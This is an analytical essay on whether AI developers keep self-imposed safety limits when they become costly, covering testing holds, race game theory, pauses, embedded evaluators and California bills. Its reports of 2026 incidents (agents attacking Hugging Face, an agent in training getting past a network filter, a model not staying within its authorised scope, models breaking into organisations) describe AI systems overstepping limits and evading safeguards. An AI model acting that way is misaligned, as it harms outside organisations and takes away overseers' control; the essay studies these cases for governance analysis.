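The study can show how such risks arise but not how common they are, and Ali and colleagues did not count how many people suffered after raising a concern. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may understate the risk if the most frightened employees are missing, or overstate it if people with a grievance were keener to talk.

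They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six answered, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but a company could repeat this check in an afternoon by asking its own product managers who would test their next model.

### From a principle to a launch date

The example below is invented, but Ali and colleagues heard accounts of missing budgets, late reviews and pressure to launch. A company plans to finish training a model on 4 May, give the testers three weeks, spend a week on repairs and launch on 1 June.

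| Stage | What happens | Does the hold still bind the team? |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The company says that safety comes before speed. | No, because there is no rule yet. |
| Rule | The company requires three weeks of outside testing. | Yes |
| Budget | Executives set no money aside, so the head of safety asks the training team to pay the testers. | Yes, if the team agrees to pay |
| Schedule | Executives announce the launch for 1 June. | Yes, if training finishes on time |
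| Delay | Training finishes on 18 May. The launch date stays the same. | **No. The constraint drops out here.** |
| Testing | The testers get ten days and report a serious fault on 28 May. | No |
| Launch | Nobody below the chief executive can postpone the launch, and nobody asks him to. | No |
| Record | The company's website says that outside experts tested the model. | No, but it looks as if it did. |

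Nobody in this story decided to abandon the hold. On 18 May the company still needed 28 days for testing and repairs but had only 14 before the launch. The launch date was fixed and training had overrun, so testing was the only part of the plan the company could shorten.

The company could prevent this by defining the launch date as the end of training plus 28 days. A two-week delay in training would then move the launch to 15 June and leave the testers their three weeks. The company could announce the date after the testers report, since customers might dislike an uncertain one. It should also specify who can grant an exception, so that someone has to sign for a shorter test.

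The interviews also support earlier involvement. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at a large company, thought most of the anger about late reviews would disappear if teams came to him early. Early involvement can reduce surprises in the last month, but it cannot replace the hold, since nobody can fully test a model that doesn't exist yet.

Changing the targets is harder. Someone once advised Dave that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main targets. A target for testing days would be easy to measure and would protect the schedule. But a team could meet it as company B did, by giving testers three full weeks and a narrow question. An occasional trial with known faults would reveal this.

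Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often used existing or expected regulation to win support from their leaders, especially in companies with established legal departments. Appeals to long-term profit also worked, but according to several of the studies they tended to produce superficial measures, because a company that acts to protect its reputation can stop once its reputation is safe.

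### When a rival may not wait

A company with enough money, time and authority to hold back a release may still drop the hold because a rival is about to launch. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe races that push developers to release systems before adequate testing, and add that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. Whether a company can escape such a race depends on what it would gain by releasing early while its rivals wait.

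Imagine two developers, A and B, that each decide whether to accept the three-week hold. The numbers below are invented. They stand for everything that matters to a developer, including its revenue, its reputation and its own wish to avoid harm. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| **A refuses** | *t*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather both wait (a payoff of 3 each) than both refuse (2 each). The worst outcome for either is to wait alone and lose customers to the rival. The payoff from refusing while the other waits is *t*.

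**If refusing alone pays 4.** Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B accepts. A's expected payoffs are:

- Accept: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Refuse: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Refusing is better by 2 − *p*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, A gains at least 1 by refusing, even if B is certain to wait. B reasons the same way, so both refuse and get 2, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about B doesn't help, because A's best choice is the same whatever B does.

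A penalty can change that choice. If the penalty for refusing to wait is more than 1 point, A does better to wait when it is sure B will wait. If the penalty is more than 2 points, A does better to wait whatever B does. A regulator who catches only half of the violations has to double these penalties. The Seoul commitments provide no penalty, and Rost says voluntary commitments of this kind are what actually governs the most capable AI systems.

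**If refusing alone pays 2.5.** This could happen if customers preferred the tested model, or if the developer that launched early worried about being blamed for an accident. A's payoff from accepting is still 3*p*, but the payoff from refusing is now lower:

- Refuse: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Accepting and refusing have the same expected value for A when 3*p* = 2 + 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.8. A does better by accepting if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to wait. At 90%, A expects 2.7 from accepting and 2.45 from refusing. At 70%, it expects 2.1 from accepting and 2.35 from refusing.

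Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two developers that both want to wait can still refuse to if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to wait. Verification alone may solve this. If the testers confirm to both developers that they have both models and will keep them for three weeks, each developer's estimate that the other will wait can rise above 80% without any threat of punishment.

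More rivals make this harder. Suppose one refusal would spoil the result for everyone who waits, and A has five rivals, each 90% likely to accept independently of the others. The chance that all five accept is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, well below the 80% that A needs.

### Promises that depend on the rival

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a constraint only if others accept it too. A might say, "We will hold every model for three weeks as long as B does." In the assurance game, this protects A from waiting alone, so A can make the promise sincerely and keep it. The promise needs a precise condition, such as a letter from the testers by a certain date. A vague condition, such as "if our competitors act responsibly", would let A decide afterwards whether it had been met.

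In the prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise means little by itself, because A gains by breaking its word once B is waiting. Repetition can help, because B can retaliate at the next release. Suppose each company promises to wait at every release until the other fails to wait, and never to wait again after that. By cheating now, A gains 1 point at this release (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point at every later release (2 instead of 3). If A expects more than one further release on average, and values future points as much as present ones, it does better to keep the promise.

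That argument for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fails if either company believes the next model will decide the race, because then no later release matters much. It also fails if B cannot verify whether A cheated.

### Telling the two cases apart

If a developer does better by launching while its rival waits than it would if both waited, *t* is above 3 and the companies need enforcement, either from a regulator or through retaliation by the rival. Otherwise, *t* is below 3 and verification may be enough.

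Public statements are little help in telling the two cases apart, because in both, each developer would rather everyone wait than no one wait. Each can therefore truthfully say that it would like everyone to slow down.

Past launches are more informative. If a developer released a model a few weeks before a rival's similar one, the developer's sales records show how many customers it won and how many remained six months later. A lasting gain suggests that *t* is high, while one that disappears when the rival launches suggests that it is low. The comparison is imperfect because no two models are equally good, and it leaves out any value a developer places on safety for its own sake.

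Customers' behaviour also helps show how much a company gains by launching early. If banks and hospitals refuse to buy a model without an outside test report, launching before the report is ready wins few of them. Company forecasts would be better evidence, since they show what executives expected to gain when they chose the launch date. Outsiders rarely see these forecasts, but a regulator may be able to demand them.

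The most direct test is to give a developer good evidence that its rival is waiting and see what it does. If it waits too, its payoffs probably resemble the assurance game. If it launches, it probably gains more by launching while its rival waits, unless it doubted the evidence. One launch isn't enough to be sure, and a developer that knows about the test may wait once to make a good impression.

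A developer's response to a proposed agreement can also show why it refuses to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that wants both companies to wait should welcome a penalty that binds them equally, because the penalty raises its payoff from 2 to 3. In an assurance game, it should at least welcome inspection of both companies. If a developer opposes every penalty and inspection, even those that would bind its rival equally, perhaps neither table describes it. It may think that the proposed inspectors are incompetent or would leak its secrets. Or it may prefer that nobody waits, in which case competition is not its reason for refusing the hold.

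## Whether self-imposed limits hold when they become expensive

A company that limits itself writes the rule, pays for it and usually judges whether it has complied. If the invented company keeps its three-week hold while no rival is near a launch, nobody learns much about what it will do when one is. Since 2023, frontier developers have given outsiders several chances to see what happens when a limit becomes expensive. The same five questions apply to each case:

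- Who set the limit?
- What did it cost?
- Who could undo it?
- Who outside the company could check it?
- What happened when it applied?

The public record is incomplete in a way that makes companies look better. Companies can announce that they paused a training run, but they rarely disclose that they considered a pause and decided against it. The cases can therefore show how limits hold or fail, but not how often.

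### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. No law required the promise, and keeping it would mean OpenAI couldn't use the same chips to train or run its products.

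The promise was smaller than "20%" suggests, because it was a share of what the company had secured by a fixed date. If that was 100 units, the team would get 20 over four years, or 5 a year. If the company grew to use 400 units a year, the team's 5 would be just over 1% of the total.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which dissolved the team and moved its members elsewhere. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

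OpenAI could argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that its other safety research counts towards the total. But the promise included no yearly schedule, no published total and no outside auditor. The leadership could therefore abandon it gradually by refusing individual budget requests, and outsiders heard about the shortfall only from a departing leader and unnamed sources. A promise of 5 units by July 2024, checked by an outside auditor, would have been harder to evade.

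### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic pledged to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short of the next level's requirements. The company defined the levels and tested its own models, and its board could approve changes to the policy.

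Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with those protections, so it kept that part of its policy. But in 2023 the company had also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", including tests that would warn it when a model was getting close to ASL-4. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy contained broad thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests.

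Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels work. That revision came seven months before the launch, which makes it less likely that Anthropic rewrote the promise to release this model. But the company could have been more open about the change. It left the promise's removal off its main list of revisions, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find out.

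Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published roadmaps for safety work and reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

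A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example of this reasoning. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone would seem to lower the chance of a good outcome.

The comparison leaves out two things. A rival may get there first whether or not Anthropic continues, and Anthropic's progress may push rivals to hurry. Anthropic's chief executive concedes the second point: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose this pressure lowers the rivals' chance of a good outcome from 60% to 50%, and let *w* be the probability that Anthropic gets there first. The chance of a good outcome if Anthropic continues is then:

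80*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 30*w*

This exceeds 60, the figure for stopping, only if *w* is above one third. So the case for carrying on depends on how likely Anthropic is to win, how much safer it is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up. Anthropic has a reason to be optimistic about all three.

Critics also objected to the loss of fixed thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that danger could then rise gradually without any single moment to set off an alarm. The new condition also may not apply often. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic decides whether a two-month lead is "significant".

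### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The two-week pause affected models it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

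A wider pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites, so the trigger is not entirely clear.

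OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in late September. On 18 November, Inc. Russia reported, OpenAI said the model was delayed because it needed more time to meet the company's internal safety standards. A delayed product can still earn money later, so the delay cost OpenAI less than cancelling the model would have.

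These limits held when they applied, and they were probably expensive. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure there, but its rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, including two that Anthropic announced on 9 November.

OpenAI's leadership set the pauses and could end them when it felt confident in the new safeguards. Outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's account. Three researchers had six days on site in total for the one outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

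The pauses also came after the harm. OpenAI's executives had put speed first when two employees warned them about poor monitoring, and they accepted a far more expensive stop only after the company's models had carried out an attack. By then, continuing was expensive too. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a company that expects lawsuits may pause to protect itself, so the pauses are weak evidence that it would accept the same cost without an incident.

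Anthropic also slowed down that summer, after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rule written in advance would have specified which incidents stop which work and who confirms that the work has stopped.

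### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators constrain a company because they take up staff time, could leak trade secrets and may publish findings it would rather keep private.

Both companies first tried to soften the arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them, and announced its terms on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic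 and Apollo at OpenAI differ most in how the evaluators can use what employees tell them:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo can ask for others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
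| Veto over findings | None | None merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publishing what staff say | Same redaction rules | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR's staff have company laptops and office space. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

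The other three arrangements at OpenAI are also limited. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

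"Employee's access" is a vague standard, but it excludes some arrangements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter employees who have something worrying to report.

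OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a fair defence of a pilot, and each extra person with access to secrets does create a security risk. But neither point explains why Altman promised more in September. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had created it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, was harsher.

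Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise but did not fully keep it, since METR has no access to model architecture. In his reply to Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz argues that neither company has fully kept the pledge of employee-like access because each has intellectual property to protect.

This limit is easier to check than a pause because the evaluators know what access they received and can tell the public. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and published an estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The report came shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut and led to calls for regulation. But investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up, so a report that Anthropic had hidden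 a dangerous fault would be a harder test of METR's freedom to publish.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so any signatory could withdraw and suffer only damage to its reputation.

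The accord extends a commitment to companies that had made few of their own, but it may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord, which call for independent assessments of its safety controls. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. A company that has made two promises about the same thing can fulfil the weaker one and report success, so anyone checking it should start from the strongest promise still in force.

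Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the accord asks for an auditor. How much this helps depends largely on who hires the auditor and what it can publish. An auditor that can see only what a company chooses to show would leave a regulator with the same problem as before.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, but the detailed accounts of training pauses and embedded evaluators in 2026 are about OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three companies may have delayed work without announcing it, so outsiders have less evidence to judge them by.

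Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg cited the delay as a reason an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Meta set this limit itself and could end it, and the public has only Zuckerberg's word for the company's reasons. His position is consistent if companies can be trusted to stop when they should. It would fail if only some companies stopped, because they would lose customers and the others would determine how fast the industry moves.

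When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, it restricted initial access. Limited access reduces the number of outsiders who can misuse a model, but it doesn't slow training or protect the company from dangers in its own use of the model. According to the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the companies that weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", an endorsement that committed xAI to nothing. The accord is the clearest constraint xAI accepted in the following weeks. Mowshowitz doubts that written risk assessments would restrain xAI or Meta, because he can't see how to specify a report that either company would find hard to game.

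### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, unlike the summer pauses, this one did not follow an incident or a credible concern about one.

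The delay also takes staff away from other work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If rivals are three months apart, a six-week delay is almost half of that gap.

But Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. Researchers can test new methods on small models during the delay and use the best methods in January. If this recovers two weeks, the net loss is four weeks.

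The delay also put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if its main rival had slowed down too. According to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, safety problems had held OpenAI back by about as much during the autumn. Both companies may therefore have been waiting at the same time, without any agreement to do so. If so, the delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if OpenAI were about to launch.

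The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Such a large move so soon after a debut is hard to interpret, and Amodei could not have counted on it. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that shareholders would never accept a delay.

Another commenter asked whether the pause was real. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Readers can't tell from the announcement, but METR's staff inside the company might be able to, if their access covers the training schedule and they can publish what they find. Anthropic would make the delay far more credible by asking them to confirm the original start date and how it used its computers in the meantime.

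January will be the harder test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, but the company will judge this itself. Outsiders can compare the result with Anthropic's standard if the company publishes it before January, but if it describes the standard only after training has begun, they will have to trust that it didn't change the standard.

Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before it helps to build its successor. A hold before public release would come too late for this, because the company could already be using the model internally. The limit's weakest point is that Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. A team in a hurry would have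 a reason to call its model a small improvement, just as the overworked reviewer's colleagues learned to describe theirs as minor updates.

In November, nine months after version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause, the company voluntarily postponed a major training run. Its written policy does not seem to have required the delay. However, a policy that only permits a pause leaves the decision to whoever runs the company, so future leaders under more pressure could decide differently without breaking any promise.

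### Asking for a limit and accepting one alone

A company can call for an industry-wide limit without giving anything up until others agree, but if it adopts the limit alone, it makes sacrifices immediately. Comparing the limits it proposes for everyone with those it adopts alone can show how far its restraint depends on its rivals.

Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days his own company, Anthropic, has accepted without such a law. The comparison is rough, since the law might cover fewer models than Anthropic's rule does. Anthropic may also want to try a short wait first. Still, the difference is what one would expect from a developer that thinks a long wait is right but fears losing ground if it waits alone.

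OpenAI made its own request the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards that would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors.

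OpenAI also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. If that is the main obstacle, the remedy is verification. But the proposal does not say who would verify compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports, citing criticism from The Next Web.

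OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It has accepted a small constraint alone by agreeing to publish its own figures, even though competitors could learn from them. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A rival could therefore meet a perplexity limit while building a more dangerous model. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

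An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), was more specific about what other developers should do. If a developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work and other developers are told. They pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after reaching particular safety thresholds. Under such a scheme, OpenAI's stop in September could have led other companies to pause, but each company decided for itself.

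These requests can still be sincere, because a developer may want everyone to wait but refuse to wait alone, as the payoff model showed.

### What the employees want

More than 1,100 people had signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" by the afternoon it became public, according to The AI Daily Brief. They included ordinary employees as well as executives and senior scientists such as Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The letter therefore does not show a split between staff and leaders.

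The signatories asked for less than the title may suggest. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request for government support of an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. These tools would make a slowdown possible but would not start one. The letter is therefore strong evidence that many people at these companies want the option of a collective limit, but weak evidence that they would accept a limit that others did not share.

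In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

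The companies disputed that account. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned the delay to pretraining, whose details Amodei announced six days later. The sources were anonymous and may not be typical of the thousands of people who work there. But people inside the companies have seen unreleased models that outsiders cannot examine.

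The limits these employees discussed would affect different people. Keeping a model inside the company would mostly hurt the sales side, since researchers could keep building and using it. Anthropic's spokesperson made a related point, warning that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Stopping training would interrupt the researchers' own work. If the people who train the models support a halt to training, they are accepting a constraint on themselves, and their executives can't dismiss them as outsiders who would lose nothing.

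## Support for regulation in general and opposition to particular bills

The laws that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in November 2026 have not yet been written. A company's response to an actual bill is better evidence than such a request of whether it will accept a constraint, because a bill specifies duties, deadlines and fines.

Suppose a state bill would require the invented company's three-week hold by law, and the company opposes it while repeating that it supports regulation. The company may have good reasons, and outsiders can check them because legislators amend bills in public and companies write dated letters about each version. If the company objects to a vague definition and the legislature fixes it, the company should oppose the bill less strongly. If it finds a new objection after every amendment, the definition was probably not its main concern.

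Comparing a company's general support for regulation with its position on a particular bill requires knowing what the company said about regulation, what the bill would require of it, which changes it asked for, and where it stood after the legislature made or refused them. The bill's requirements for the company are easy to overlook. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, supported California's SB 1047 in a letter that said it "would not face any new burdens" under the bill, so the letter is not evidence that Notion would accept a constraint.

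### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to a California Assembly analysis, their developers would have had to:

- protect the model with cybersecurity safeguards and be able to shut it down completely
- assess before release whether it could cause critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
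- hire an outside auditor to check their compliance
- let employees report violations to the state without punishment

If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The state's attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation.

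Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as putting into law what the largest AI companies had already promised. In another California Assembly analysis, committee staff similarly wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers claimed to follow. If so, these companies would have had to change little about their practices. The new burden would have been the risk of fines and lawsuits, and the loss of the freedom to change those practices later.

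Most of the large developers still objected. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it supported the goal of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Meta's deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, shared Wiener's goals but complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also expressed concerns in a letter, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024). But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted on X in late August that California should probably pass the bill. Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google also signed a letter supporting it, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI*.

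The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in high-risk settings.

### A company that listed its conditions

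Anthropic's position is the easiest to test because the company stated its conditions in advance. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of its amendments. If they made only some, the company said it "may or may not" support the bill.

Its central request was to replace most enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards. Companies would write their own safety protocols, and the state would punish those that had none or lied about theirs. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so a state agency might require the wrong ones.

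The legislature made some of the changes in mid-August. A year later, Wiener's SB 53 met several of the requests that SB 1047 had not:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No new agency to set standards | Agency dropped, but another one got some of its powers | No such agency |
| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Narrower, but the attorney general could still seek a court order | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow one's own framework |
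| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Unchanged | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Unchanged | No such duty |
| Narrower whistleblower protection, for employees only | Unchanged | Employees only, but it also covers serious dangers to the public |
| Quality of the safety protocol counts towards liability | Included | Not included |

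Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed as the bill was amended. On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign. In 2025 it supported SB 53 outright. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic's stated objections were its real reasons for not supporting the original bill.

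However, SB 53 also required little change from Anthropic, which told the legislature that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Anthropic endorsed the bill even though it lacked liability for catastrophes, which the company had called the core of its 2024 proposal. Its support for SB 53 therefore shows that it will accept a legal duty to continue what it does, but not whether it would accept a law that stopped one of its releases.

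Companies can evade even a light law. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and sees this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company might have an innocent reason to do this, since lawyers want a document that promises only what the statute demands. But a regulator would then be enforcing the weaker of the two documents.

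### Six objections and what happened when legislators met them

The other companies did not publish conditions as detailed as Anthropic's, so their objections are harder to test. Their objections to SB 1047 fall into six kinds.

OpenAI objected almost entirely to the bill coming from a state rather than the federal government, which legislators in California could not fix. Wiener replied that the company's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing protocols against chemical and biological weapons, which it considered a matter of national security. State laws could also leave a company with 50 different sets of rules.

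The federal bills that OpenAI supported offer one test of this objection. Its letter named three, which it described as backing the US AI Safety Institute, giving researchers access to AI resources and paying for education. None of them, as described, would have constrained OpenAI. Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but it was willing to accept state ones because it doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies still took different positions on the bill, which suggests that a preference for federal rules alone did not determine their positions.

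A second complaint concerned the trigger, the test for which models or companies a law covers. Newsom raised it in his veto message, but he later signed SB 53, which did not meet his objection because its main duties also fall only on the largest developers. Perhaps a crude trigger bothered him less because SB 53's duties were light.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, also objected to who the bills covered. In August 2024 it argued in a joint letter that the impact of SB 1047 went "far beyond 'Big Tech'" and reached independent laboratories and academics (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). When SB 53 exempted smaller companies from most duties, the same association and two others objected that small companies can build dangerous models too. A legislator who tried to address the first objection by exempting smaller companies would therefore have drawn the second,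 although the two are compatible if the association wants coverage to depend on what a model can do.

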